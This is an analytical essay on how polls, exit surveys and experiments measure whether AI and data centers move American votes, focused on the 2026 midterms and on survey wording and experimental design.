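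Both benchmarks are now old. Gallup's published results from its May 2026 survey cover whether abortion should be legal and whether it is moral, but not whether people vote on it, so the 32% from 2024 seems to be the latest reading. That figure may well be too high for 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Abortion likely won’t motivate voters in 2026* cites surveys by the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI) in which the share of Democrats who called abortion critical to their choice of candidate fell from 55% in 2024 to 36% in 2025.

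The share of threshold voters also depends heavily on the answer options. *Two in three say candidate must share their views on gun policy*, by De Pinto, Backus and colleagues, describes a CBS News poll that asked whether a candidate had to agree with the respondent on guns to get their vote or could disagree and still get it. With no middle option, 66% said the candidate had to agree, nearly three times Gallup's share in 2017. The figures in PRRI's *Who Thinks Their Freedoms to Buy or Own a Gun Are Restricted* fall between those two, with 41% of Republicans, 40% of Democrats and 30% of independents saying they would only vote for a candidate who shared their views on access to guns. These surveys differ in other ways too, but if someone publishes a two-option threshold question on AI, its result shouldn't be compared directly with Gallup's 24% and 32%.

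Without a threshold question on AI, which would ask whether people would vote only for candidates who share their view, we can't directly compare it with abortion or guns as a voting issue. Demand Progress's 46% is no substitute, because people will much more readily say an issue makes them "less likely" to vote for a candidate than say they would "only" vote for one who agrees with them.

The lack of a threshold figure for AI probably has more to do with AI being new to electoral politics, and not yet having two familiar sides, than with who sponsored the polls. Sponsors may still have had some influence on which questions pollsters asked. The AI Policy Institute's stated mission includes showing that the public has valid concerns about AI, and a small threshold share would not help much with that. But a small share would help AI companies and their allies, and they don't seem to have published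 a threshold figure either.

Gallup's abortion question works because nearly everyone has a side. In May 2026, 53% of adults called themselves pro-choice and 42% pro-life, and voters could tell most candidates' side from their party alone. "A candidate who shares your views on AI" is much vaguer, and people with very different worries about AI could all say yes to it.

A better version would start with one policy, such as requiring companies to pass a government safety test before they release their most powerful systems. The pollster would ask whether respondents support or oppose it, then offer Gallup's three options about that policy. The results would still depend on people predicting their own behavior, but they would show how many people are on each side.

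### Which side the voters are on

The 32% who would only vote for a candidate who shared their views on abortion consisted of 23% who were pro-choice, 8% who were pro-life and 1% who were neither. Pro-choice candidates therefore had a 15-point advantage among these voters. This was partly because more Americans were pro-choice, but mostly because pro-choice voters were more likely to set this condition (40%, compared with 22% of pro-life voters).

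In May 2020, Gallup found that 30% of pro-life Americans would only vote for a candidate who shared their view on abortion, compared with 19% of pro-choice Americans. Between 2020 and 2024, the share of all registered voters who said this rose from 24% to 32%. That rise suggests abortion was becoming more important to voters, but it doesn't show that the more intense side had switched from pro-life to pro-choice.

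In 2017, 23% of Republicans and 25% of Democrats said a candidate had to share their views on guns. In 2015, the share was 40% among people who wanted less strict gun laws, according to Townhall's *Poll*. Gun owners were more likely than other voters to set this condition in 2017, by 30% to 20%, but they were probably a minority of voters, since 43% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats said they had a gun. Voters without guns may therefore have made up as many of those setting the condition as gun owners did, which doesn't fit the popular picture of gun owners as the single-issue voters.

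Suppose 100 of 1,000 voters will only vote for a candidate who shares their view on AI. One candidate wants strict limits on AI and the other wants faster development. The effect on the result depends on how the 100 divide between the two positions and how many of them already supported the candidate they agree with.

| How the 100 divide | Already supported the candidate they agree with | Change in the margin |
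|---|---|---|
| 50 for limits, 50 for speed | Half of each group | None |
| 80 for limits, 20 for speed | Half of each group | 6 points toward limits |
| 80 for limits, 20 for speed | Nine-tenths of each group | 1.2 points toward limits |

In the first row, 25 voters switch in each direction and cancel out. In the second, 40 switch toward limits and 10 toward speed, a net gain of 30 voters for limits, each of whom moves the margin by two votes. In the third, only eight switch toward limits and two toward speed, because most of the others were already voting in line with their views on AI. A threshold share of 10% can therefore swing a close district by a wide margin or have no net effect.

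Abortion in 2024 was closest to the third row. Brenan and Saad found that all the increase since 2022 had come from Democrats, 52% of whom now set this condition, up from 37%. Since candidates usually take their party's position on abortion, Brenan and Saad thought the change was unlikely to affect whom Democrats voted for but could raise their turnout. Each additional voter shifts the margin half as much as one who switches candidates.

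AI was less divided by party, at least in 2025, so it could have more in common with the second row. The "much more" and "much less" answers in the Demand Progress poll give a rough idea of how the people with the strongest views divided:

| | Much less likely to vote for a member who would block state AI laws | Much more likely |
|---|---|---|
| All likely voters | 24% | 10% |
| Democrats | 24% | 10% |
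| Republicans | 18% | 13% |
| Independents | 28% | 7% |

Independents were the most one-sided, at four to one against the bill, and they also have the weakest ties to a party. This is probably the most encouraging result in these polls for anyone hoping to build an AI-risk constituency, but that depends on whether people who answer "much less likely" would actually vote differently.

### What a "less likely" answer is worth

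Respondents can say that a position would change their vote without having to act on it. The hypothetical Republican bookkeeper in Ohio might well say she would be less likely to vote for her congressman if he blocked state AI laws. That would be true even if her chance of voting for him fell only from 98% to 97%. Her Democratic neighbor could say the same about the congressman even if he would never have voted for a Republican. Demand Progress would count both of them in its 46%, although the congressman would have lost almost no support.

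The poll contains a sign that people were answering this way. Just before the vote question, Demand Progress asked whether states should be allowed to make their own laws on AI, and 52% said yes while 35% said no. On the vote question, 46% said they would be less likely to support a member who backed the bill, and 30% said they would be more likely. On each side, nearly nine people said the bill would affect their vote for every ten who had an opinion on state AI laws.

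Almost everyone with an opinion on this issue seems to have said they would vote on it, while on most issues far fewer would. This suggests that respondents used the second question to repeat their answer to the first, not to say how strongly they felt. It's also hard to believe that 30% of likely voters would reward a member of Congress for blocking state AI laws. If that figure is inflated, the 46% from the same question probably is too.

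The earlier questions may also have influenced the answers. Before asking about votes, Demand Progress asked whether people trusted AI companies to prioritize safety, whether large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, and whether developers should have to meet minimum safety standards. Large majorities gave answers critical of the industry each time, with 70% distrusting the companies. By the seventh question, respondents had spent several minutes thinking about what was wrong with the AI industry, which few voters do just before they vote.

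Other polls include arguments in their questions. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, 84% of respondents agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems as they become more powerful, and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. The question combined two claims and gave no argument against either. Many of the institute's other questions gave both supporters' and critics' arguments, and majorities still favored safety rules, so one-sided wording doesn't explain all of the support for regulation.

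The alternative people are offered matters at least as much. The institute had people compare three approaches to AI regulation in pairs. A temporary ban on more powerful systems beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory guardrails by 66% to 21%. Similarly, 57% preferred keeping data centers out of their community to allowing them with no AI-specific regulation, but 38% did when the alternative was allowing them with AI guardrails.

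The hands-off candidate in the institute's 2024 poll was therefore easy to beat. In a real race, a candidate who opposes strict rules can say he favors sensible guardrails, and many voters will have trouble telling the two candidates apart. The 76% would then shrink even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

Abortion has been a voting issue for far longer than AI, and there may be a similar gap between what people say about it and what they do. Gomez (2026), in *Abortion matters to voters — but it may not mobilize them, poll suggests*, covers a survey of three battleground states that the firm Impact Research conducted with Reproductive Freedom for All, an abortion rights group. In the survey, abortion remained a deciding issue in choosing candidates, but it was unclear whether it would get people to vote.

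### Whether a campaign would make the answers come true

Pollsters can reasonably reply to these criticisms that most people have heard little about AI policy from candidates, so a question with no background partly measures how little they have heard. A campaign would tell them what each candidate wants to do and why it matters. A question that supplies the same information might therefore be a better guide to how people would vote after a campaign, even if it is a poor guide to how they would vote today.

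The AI Policy Institute, which wanted to shape public opinion as well as gauge it, acknowledged in 2024 that AI was less salient than other political topics and attributed this to the technology's moderate effects so far. Voters seemed to expect this to change, since 73% said AI would become a more important political issue for them. In June 2026, 74% of likely voters still expected AI to become a more important political issue. The two questions were not identical, but they suggest that voters have expected AI to grow in political importance for some time. That same month, 1% of Echelon's sample chose AI as the country's biggest issue.

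A bigger difficulty is that voters in a campaign hear from at least two sides. The Rainey Center tested arguments in favor of data centers, and these also raised support. After voters heard about newer facilities with gel-based cooling that needs very little water, 37% said they had become more supportive and 6% less. The prospect of upgrades to the electric grid made 42% more supportive. People who have just heard one argument in a survey probably tend to go along with it, and many would go along with the reply. Treating the AI Policy Institute's prompted answers as a forecast would mean treating the Rainey Center's the same way, and the two forecasts would conflict.

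Campaigns also tell voters which party is on which side. A Demand Progress poll came close to simulating this. It told respondents that Republicans wanted to add the block on state AI laws to the annual military funding bill and that Democrats opposed this, then gave each party's argument and asked which one they agreed with more.

| | Allow state AI laws, or not (no party named) | Keep the block out of the military bill, or not (both parties named) |
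|---|---|---|
| All likely voters | 52% to 35% | 48% to 30% |
| Democrats | 57% to 30% | 65% to 16% |
| Republicans | 47% to 41% | 32% to 44% |
| Independents | 54% to 34% | 53% to 27% |

The overall lead for opponents of the block hardly changed, from 17 points to 18. But Republicans moved from narrowly favoring state AI laws to siding with their party by 12 points, while Democrats' margin against the block grew from 27 points to 49. The second question was also about what belongs in a military bill, so the two results aren't fully comparable. Still, the shift suggests that a partisan fight over AI could leave total support for regulation unchanged while removing many of the voters who might have crossed party lines for it. More people might feel strongly about AI, but fewer of them would have to choose between it and their party.

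## What voters said in the November 2026 election surveys

In the main survey of the November 2026 midterms, 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. A smaller survey, which OpenAI paid for, suggests that figures like these depend heavily on the wording of the question. Voters should find it easier to say how they voted and what influenced them after an election than to predict their vote during the campaign, though they can still misjudge their own motives.

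### How the surveys reached voters

In a traditional exit poll, interviewers stand outside randomly selected polling places and approach voters at a fixed interval, such as every fifth or ninth. Those who agree fill out a short, confidential questionnaire and put it in a box, according to ABC News' *What you need to know about the Election Day Voter Poll* (2026). But most Americans now vote before election day, as David Scott, who oversees election services at the Associated Press (AP), notes in PBS News Hour Classroom's *Monitoring the midterms* (2026). Interviewers who work only on election day miss those voters.

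The AP Voter Poll combines interviews at polling places with a much larger survey by phone and internet. WGAU's *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes the steps. Starting on 22 October, the pollsters contacted registered voters drawn at random from state voter files. They added members of two standing panels, one of which recruits some members through internet advertising. They planned a second contact around election day with people who had not yet voted, to confirm whether and how they voted. Interviewers also went to polling places in 15 states. The pollsters planned about 75,000 interviews by phone and internet and 25,000 in person. The AP's election-night report, in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), describes a survey of about 80,000 voters.

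The NBC and CBS exit polls were this same survey, which the research firm SSRS ran for the AP and six television networks (SSRS, 2026). NBC's 56%, CBS's "over half" and the AP's finding that about one in four voters called AI data centers "crucial" therefore don't independently confirm one another. The AP's "one in four" is presumably NBC's 23%, rounded.

An ordinary pre-election poll has to rely on voters' intentions. The *National Pre-election Study* (2026) interviewed 3,915 likely voters between 27 and 30 October, some of whom had already voted, and asked whom they did, will or would vote for in the House election. The AP Voter Poll starts in much the same way, but its staff then try to find out who really voted. In the 2025 edition, SSRS (2025) gave people it could not reach again an estimated probability of voting and kept their original choice of candidate. Once officials have counted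 the votes, SSRS also adjusts the sample to match the result.

That adjustment corrects for having too many Democrats or Republicans in the sample, but not for having too many people who follow politics closely. Few people answer these surveys. In 2024 the response rate for the random part of AP VoteCast, one of the AP Voter Poll's predecessors, was 2.4%, according to AP-NORC's *AP VoteCast* (2025). If the people who respond pay more attention to the news than those who don't, they are also more likely to have followed the fight over data centers, and the 56% is somewhat too high. Sampling error matters much less, because with 80,000 respondents it would be about half a point, even allowing for weighting.

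### AI beside corruption and the cost of living

Lundry lists the issues that voters in NBC's results called a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

| Issue | Crucial or major factor |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% |
| Cost of living | 89% |
| War in Iran | 74% |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% |
| AI and data centers | 56% |

These shares add up to 382%, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major. By that standard, 56% is fairly low, and it is 17 points behind the next issue.

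The 23% who said "crucial" are a narrower group, close in size to the 30% of registered voters who told Gallup in October that data center construction was extremely important to their vote. That similarity makes it less likely that either result is a fluke. But in the AP's results, corruption and the cost of living were well ahead on "crucial" answers too. CBS News similarly called data centers a major factor for over half of voters but "not the most crucial issue". When asked to name the top issue facing the country, most voters said the economy or the state of democracy, according to PBS News.

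The 56% who called the issue crucial could include supporters of data centers, such as people who want the tax revenue, although there were probably few of them, since 76% opposed having a data center in their community. Voters may also oppose a local project without wanting Congress to restrict data centers everywhere. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which 65% of New Jersey voters opposed data centers in their own town and 52% opposed them in New Jersey. The same voters split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, which is the question members of Congress mainly deal with.

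Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers in Hart Research's separate exit poll for Climate Power, NJTODAY.NEWS reports. Some of that advantage may reflect a general preference for Democrats in 2026, because they also had at least a slight advantage on several major issues in the AP Voter Poll, including the economy and corruption. The Hart result is decent evidence that opposing data centers was the safer position for a candidate, but weak evidence that the position won many votes, because a party can have a large advantage on an issue that decides very few votes.

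### How wording changed the answer

TrueDot's survey for OpenAI covered 1,952 registered voters nationwide and is dated 29 October, five days before the election. It asked about data centers in several ways, and Lundry reports very different results.

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| Candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" (asked directly) | 57% |
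| Candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote (after a yes-or-no question) | 33% |
| The facilities themselves affected their vote | 23% |
| Data centers should be a priority for Washington in 2027 | 10% |
| Data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |

Data centers ranked 14th of 15 issues, at 3%. NBC's October poll also found 3%, and in Cygnal's post-election survey AI was the main driver for 1%. These similar results make it less likely that OpenAI's money explains the low figure.

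The first two rows come from the two halves of TrueDot's split-sample experiment. The gap between them was 24 points, and with roughly 975 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five. OpenAI's sponsorship is less of a concern than usual for this comparison, because if the respondents were unusually friendly to data centers, they would have been about equally so in both halves.

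Asking voters how much data centers influenced their vote assumes that there was some influence. The hypothetical bookkeeper in Ohio might well answer "some", because she has heard a lot about data centers this year, dislikes them, and would find it odd to say they had nothing to do with her vote. If the pollster first asks whether data centers influenced her vote, she may realize that she would have voted Republican anyway and say no.

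NBC's result has the same weakness, because the survey asked voters how large a factor AI and data centers were without first asking a yes-or-no question. If such a question had reduced NBC's figure in the same proportion as TrueDot's, the 56% would have become about 32%. This is only a rough guide because TrueDot asked about candidates' positions, while NBC asked about the issue itself, and TrueDot's sample included people who may not have voted.

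The lower figure may be inaccurate too, because a yes-or-no question can miss people for whom data centers were one small consideration among many. A small consideration could still decide the vote of someone who was nearly undecided. The experiment covered only data centers, but an initial yes-or-no question would probably lower the figures for corruption and Iran as well, so AI's rank might not change much.

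Even the 33% is probably far above the share who would have voted differently if the candidates had taken different positions, since it can include loyal partisans whom the issue only made happier with their choice. Neither TrueDot nor NBC asked people how they would have voted in that case, and few people could answer reliably.

### The reasons voters gave

Higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centers in TrueDot's survey, ahead of harms from AI at 15% and water use at 13%. People who chose harms from AI could have been thinking of lost jobs or chatbots that endanger children, so the share who had catastrophe in mind must be smaller than 15%, perhaps much smaller.

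The worry about bills matched people's recent experience. Lundry cites *Consumer Reports* findings that about 80% of people who had lived in the same home for three years said their electricity bill had gone up, and that one in five Americans had cut back on groceries to pay their electricity bill. In University of Houston polling, 76% of Texas voters expected a new data center nearby to raise their bill. These figures don't show that data centers caused the increases, but a voter who believes they did has an ordinary financial reason to oppose a new one.

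In TrueDot's survey, 28% said a feeling that "politicians aren't listening" affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the facilities themselves. Lundry concludes that much of the anger was about who gets a say. A voter with that complaint might accept a data center after a fair local vote, and might be just as angry about a landfill that the council approved without one.

### A data center election or an affordability election

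The day after the vote, Christian Britschgi of the libertarian magazine Reason called the midterms a data center election. He relied mainly on the exit poll majority and on the local ballot measures, nearly all of which went against data centers. He also argued that the 3% share naming data centers as their top issue in NBC's October poll was more impressive than it looked, since nobody would have done so in 2024. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, similarly credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win key races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all run on hard-line positions against data centers.

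Britschgi supports data centers, so he had no political reason to exaggerate the public's dislike of them. But he had argued before the election that the backlash was helping Democrats in places like Texas, and the result let him say he had been right. He also reports that campaign operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* shortly before the election that messages against data centers were performing poorly with voters, which is some evidence against his view.

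Lundry, who built an online tracker for the local ballot measures, thinks 2026 was an affordability election and that data centers were "the part of it voters could see". In some towns, people could vote against a data center they expected to raise their power bills, while they had no way to vote against the price of groceries. He points to YouGov's tracking poll, in which inflation has been the top issue since 2022. On the eve of the election, inflation led jobs and the economy by 19 points and immigration by 23.

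The two writers agree on more than their labels suggest. Lundry thinks data centers were a real issue, but not the main one. Britschgi says it would be silly to credit the Democrats' margins to any single issue, and he accepts that much of the anger was about prices. Some campaign messages combined data centers and prices so closely that voters' responses to the two can't be separated. In South Carolina, according to Newsweek, Annie Andrews defeated a Republican senator after running ads that gave the senator a nickname based on her support for a data center and accused her of caring more about it than about the cost of living.

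It remains disputed whether Democrats would have done noticeably worse if data centers had never become an issue. At least one other factor, opposition to President Trump, was widespread enough that it could have produced a large Democratic victory without the data center issue. In the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten voters said they wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump, and just under two in ten wanted to express support. In the *National Pre-election Study*, 60% of likely voters disapproved of Trump's performance, including 51% who strongly disapproved.

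Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats when Newsweek published its count, 13 were AI "boosters" on its scorecard. But boosters may have been common among Republicans, whose average score on data centers was on the booster side of the scale. If most of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too, the 13 losses are weak evidence that positions on AI contributed to their defeats. A better test would compare boosters and skeptics within the party who were defending similar districts.

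The evidence from the Ohio Senate race has a similar problem. CBS News (2026) reports that people who opposed a data center in their community voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, who defeated Senator Jon Husted. National figures show that this pattern can arise without anyone voting on the issue. In the exit poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a local data center. In the *National Pre-election Study*, Democrats led in House races by 53% to 44%. If supporters of each party's candidates opposed data centers at the same rate as that party's members, about three in five opponents would have voted Democratic because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centers.

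Brown won by about five points, so data centers would have had to switch 2.5% of Ohio's voters from Husted to him to account for the whole margin. Nationally, only 3% in TrueDot's survey called data centers their most important issue, and many of them were presumably Democrats already. The issue probably mattered more to voters in Ohio, which had 21 of the 47 local measures, and it could also have swayed people who ranked it second or third. It may have added a point or two to Brown's margin, but it probably didn't account for all of it.

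Lundry's reading fits the national evidence better. Data centers came far below prices in every question that required people to choose between issues, and the large figures come from the other questions. A weaker version of Britschgi's view is still plausible, in which data centers helped Democrats in a few close races in states with many projects. Surveys that ask voters about their motives are a poor way to test this. It would be more convincing to compare how far the vote shifted since 2024 in similar places with and without a proposed data center, although any effect would be harder to detect because candidates in both parties had turned against data centers.

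### The missing question about AI itself

Even if data centers moved some votes, that wouldn't show that concern about AI risk did. It is also unclear how much the exit poll question was about AI. Lundry describes NBC's item as "AI and data centers", but CBS News and Reason both write "AI data centers", and Lundry uses that phrase for the AP's item. If voters saw "AI data centers", the question was about a type of building, and "AI" only described its purpose.

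With either wording, we can't tell from the answers how much of the concern reflects objections to the buildings and how much reflects fear of AI itself. Someone who fears that companies will lose control of advanced AI systems might call the issue crucial because those systems need data centers, or she might call it a minor factor because she thinks the danger lies in how companies build and test the systems and doesn't much mind where the computers are.

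Neither the 56% nor the 23% can therefore be used as an estimate of AI-risk voters in the narrow sense, and neither is strictly an upper limit. TrueDot's figures on influence are even less relevant, because it asked about candidates' positions on data centers, not on AI safety.

A future election survey could cheaply separate concern about data centers from concern about AI catastrophes. SSRS could ask a random half of its respondents about data centers and the other half about preventing catastrophic accidents or attacks involving AI, using the same scale. It could then ask those who called the issue crucial whether they had considered voting for the other party. With 80,000 respondents, even if only 1% of the second half called preventing AI catastrophes crucial, that would be about 400 people, enough to estimate roughly which party they usually support.

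## Experiments on whether AI positions change votes

In experiments Blue Rose Research published in March 2026, messages about AI raised support for Democratic candidates for governor by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points. These are among the few published estimates of how much the issue of AI changes support for a candidate. No published experiment appears to have measured how much a candidate's position on AI matters to voters who also know the candidate's party and other policies.

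### Why researchers assign positions at random

Asking voters what moved them gives unreliable answers, as TrueDot's wording experiment showed. Comparing real candidates is also unreliable, because candidates who want strict rules for AI differ from their opponents in party, money, experience and much else, and any of these could explain a strong result. If researchers instead invent the candidates and assign their AI positions at random, the candidates on each side will be alike on average in every other way, so any difference in their support must come from the AI position or from chance.

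A conjoint experiment does this for several traits at once. Suppose 1,000 respondents each choose between two invented candidates, and a computer picks each candidate's party, tax policy and AI policy at random. One respondent might see this pair:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Republican | Democrat |
| Taxes | Cut income taxes | Raise taxes on high incomes |
| AI | No new rules | Safety tests before release |

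The hypothetical bookkeeper in Ohio would pick A because of the first two rows, regardless of the third. Other respondents would see other combinations. Altogether there would be 2,000 candidates, about 1,000 with each AI policy. If respondents chose 540 of the candidates who wanted safety tests and 460 of those who wanted no new rules, the effect of the AI position would be 54% − 46% = 8 points. The same subtraction might give 70% − 30% = 40 points in favor of the respondent's own party, and 6 points for taxes.

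Political scientists call this figure the average marginal component effect. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint study of hiring systems, defines it as the mean change in the probability of a choice when one version of a trait replaces another. It is easy to misread because it averages over every kind of opponent. In about half of the pairs above, both candidates have the same AI policy, and those pairs always pull the overall share toward 50%. For that share to reach 54%, candidates who wanted safety tests must have won 58% of the pairs where the two disagreed.

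That 58% can hide a large difference between primaries and general elections:

| Invented pairs with opposite AI policies | Share won by the candidate who wants safety tests |
|---|---|
| Both candidates from the same party | 63% |
| Candidates from different parties | 53% |
| All | 58% |

Suppose that when the two candidates were from different parties, 93% of respondents chose their own party's candidate if that candidate wanted safety tests, and 87% did if the opponent wanted them. The net share whose choice depended on AI would then be 6%. This is much closer to the share of AI-risk voters than the 8 points are, and a researcher could calculate it from the same data.

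An average also doesn't show whether an issue public exists. Candidates who want safety tests would win 58% of choices if everyone leaned slightly their way, or if 16% of people always chose them and the other 84% split evenly. To distinguish these cases, researchers need several choices from each respondent to see whether the same people keep choosing those candidates. Each respondent in the hiring study made eight choices.

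### Experiments with candidates

An experiment in Toscano and Stone's survey for the Institute for Family Studies comes closest to testing whether AI positions change votes. Respondents each considered one candidate in their district, whose party and stance the researchers had assigned at random. The candidate supported making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Respondents then said whether this stance made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

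Backing liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Republican candidates who backed limits on state regulation did worse in the 17 states where Donald Trump did best in 2024, even among voters on their own side, but not in the rest of the country. Support for faster permits put off Democratic voters, while Republican voters nationally were fairly neutral.

Toscano and Stone rightly say that people's reports of shifting their vote "should be taken with a grain of salt". Respondents who said a stance made them "less likely" to vote for a candidate had no opposing candidate to choose instead. Random assignment doesn't fix that, but it does make the comparison between the three stances more believable, because people who overstate their reactions should do so about equally for all of them. So it is reasonable to conclude that liability is a safer position than blocking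 state laws, but not that either would decide many votes.

The finding about Republican states needs more caution. It comes from dividing almost 6,200 people into 36 combinations of three stances, two candidate parties, two kinds of voter and three groups of states, with an average of about 170 people in each. Before it ran the survey, the institute had also warned publicly against blocking state laws. If the finding holds up, it matters mainly for Republican primaries.

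Other research compares AI with rival issues, though only as a threat to jobs. In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in ten countries with excerpts from candidates' speeches that promised to protect workers from automation and AI, from offshoring, or from changes in what consumers buy. Promises of protection from technology won less support than the other two, although they did appeal to workers who felt vulnerable to technology. In *Technology threats to employment, issues and candidate and party preferences*, Heinrich and Witko found that the Democrats' reputation for helping workers won them little support among Americans more exposed to automation. Public worry about AI has grown since Borwein and colleagues published, so their ranking may be out of date.

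### Experiments with policies

Researchers have run more experiments on AI policies than on candidates' positions on AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

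People were 12 points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, about four times the effect of either of the other traits. Respondents in the United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety, and left-right ideology did not affect which kinds of regulation people preferred.

Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents chose a policy rather than a candidate, so they didn't have to accept a tax plan they disliked or vote against their party to get safer AI.

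The lack of an ideological divide may not last through a campaign either. The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank close to the Democratic Party, tested support for plans to stop data centers from raising electricity prices and told respondents which party was behind each one.

| Plan | 2024 Harris voters in favor | 2024 Trump voters in favor |
|---|---|---|
| "Some Democrats" would require AI companies to pay the full cost of their power | 97% | 42% |
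| "Some Republicans" would have AI companies build their own power stations voluntarily | 17% | 93% |

Some of this gap must come from the difference between a requirement and a voluntary promise. But in both descriptions the data centers would not raise prices, and it is hard to believe that 83% of Harris voters would have rejected the voluntary plan if a Democrat had proposed it. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) similarly reports a POLITICO poll in which views of data centers swung when the question tied the projects to Trump. Party seems able to overwhelm people's opinions about AI policy even when they are not choosing between candidates.

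### Blue Rose's message tests

Campaigns mostly use a simpler experiment, in which the pollster shows a message to randomly chosen respondents and compares their support for a candidate with that of people who did not see it. For example, in *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026), Blue Rose Research tested 21 messages on 5,474 people from a web panel over four days in May to find out which ones moved them toward a Democrat.

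Its research on AI tested messages for candidates for governor:

| Message | Change in support (points) | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| People, not machines, should decide about health care, job applications and legal rights | +1.9 | 95th |
| Protect families from AI scams, fake voices and deepfakes | +1.7 | 92nd |
| Protect artists and writers from AI systems that copy their work | +1.3 | 69th |
| Put children's safety first, with age checks and a ban on companion bots | +1.3 | 68th |
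| Stand up to Trump and technology billionaires over data centers | +0.6 | 30th |
| Oppose data centers that shift costs onto local communities | +0.6 | 28th |
| Use AI to prepare for extreme weather | +0.4 | 20th |

The percentiles rank each message against other political messages. House Majority PAC (2022), a Democratic campaign group, said an earlier Blue Rose result was in the top 5% of all videos the firm had tested on the same measure in the past year. In the table, 0.6 points is near the 30th percentile and 1.3 is near the 70th, so a typical message probably moved support by about one point. The best message about AI therefore did roughly one point better than a typical message about something else. The Center for American Progress found that messages about electricity bills that didn't mention AI had effects of 1.1 to 1.8 points on the House vote.

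The weak results for data center messages are surprising, given how many people oppose data centers. Perhaps voters had already heard these arguments, or the attacks on Trump and "Big Tech" only pleased people who were voting Democratic anyway. Campaign operatives also said in the fall that data center messages were performing poorly. None of the messages dealt with loss of control or mass deaths, so the results don't show whether a candidate would gain votes by talking about catastrophic risks.

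Differences this small are also hard to measure. In a simple comparison of two groups, a 1.9-point effect would exceed the margin of error only if each group had about 5,300 people. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) reports a total sample of 5,428. Blue Rose can get more precise estimates by showing each person several messages or by adjusting for how people voted before, but it still wouldn't be safe to conclude that a message at +1.7 is better than one at +1.3.

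Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* compared more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos that the firm tested between January 2025 and March 2026, and found that populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. Its example is an advertisement for an "American Stability Plan". The script says AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises a new job to anyone who loses theirs to AI, income protection up to $250,000, free health care and secure housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires.

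The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, objected in *Polling as Propaganda* that the 75% figure "has no credible empirical basis" and that mainstream economic research produces nothing close to it. ITIF accused Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation". It also complained that the accompanying poll made people choose between helping workers and enriching technology companies, as if no policy could do both.

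The objection to the job figure is a good one, because the script says AI "is projected" to eliminate the jobs without naming a source. Blue Rose's experiment could accurately measure the advertisement's effect even if the figure is false, but a campaign that ran the advertisement would have to defend the number. The advertisement also offers free health care and guaranteed work, which is a more basic problem for counting AI-risk voters, because people who liked it may have wanted those things with or without AI.

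### A before-and-after study at Harvard

Experiments on candidates and messages have mostly left out human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers it directly but does not measure votes. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions.

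Kestin and Soares asked people before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people they could match across both surveys, the average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose from seven ranges, so this was an increase of only one range.

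Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and before Soares spoke, half of them already put the danger at about 50% or higher. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. People with no interest in AI might react quite differently to the same talk.

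There was also no control group of similar people who answered both surveys without hearing the talk. Some of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice, or from wanting to be polite to a speaker still in the room. About 180 people attended, and 40 answered only the first survey. If those 40 were less impressed than the others, the matched results overstate the effect. Kestin and Soares could have addressed much of this by inviting twice as many volunteers as they had seats for, choosing who attended by lottery, and surveying everyone.

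Even a real increase in perceived danger might not change many votes. In The Argument's poll, most voters who thought extinction was likely did not put AI among their top two issues.

### What people say matters and what they choose

Research on other issues suggests that asking people how important AI is to them is a poor way to find AI-risk voters. The political scientists Thomas Leeper and Joshua Robison found in 2020 that people's own ratings of an issue's importance added little to predictions of whether they would vote on it. Someone who calls an issue very important may give it no more weight when choosing a candidate than someone who calls it minor.

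The 35% who rated AI among their most important issues in October may include few people who would base their vote on it. But AI's low ranking in polls that allow only one answer doesn't prove that candidates can ignore it, because voters who never name AI might still react when a candidate takes an unpopular position on it.

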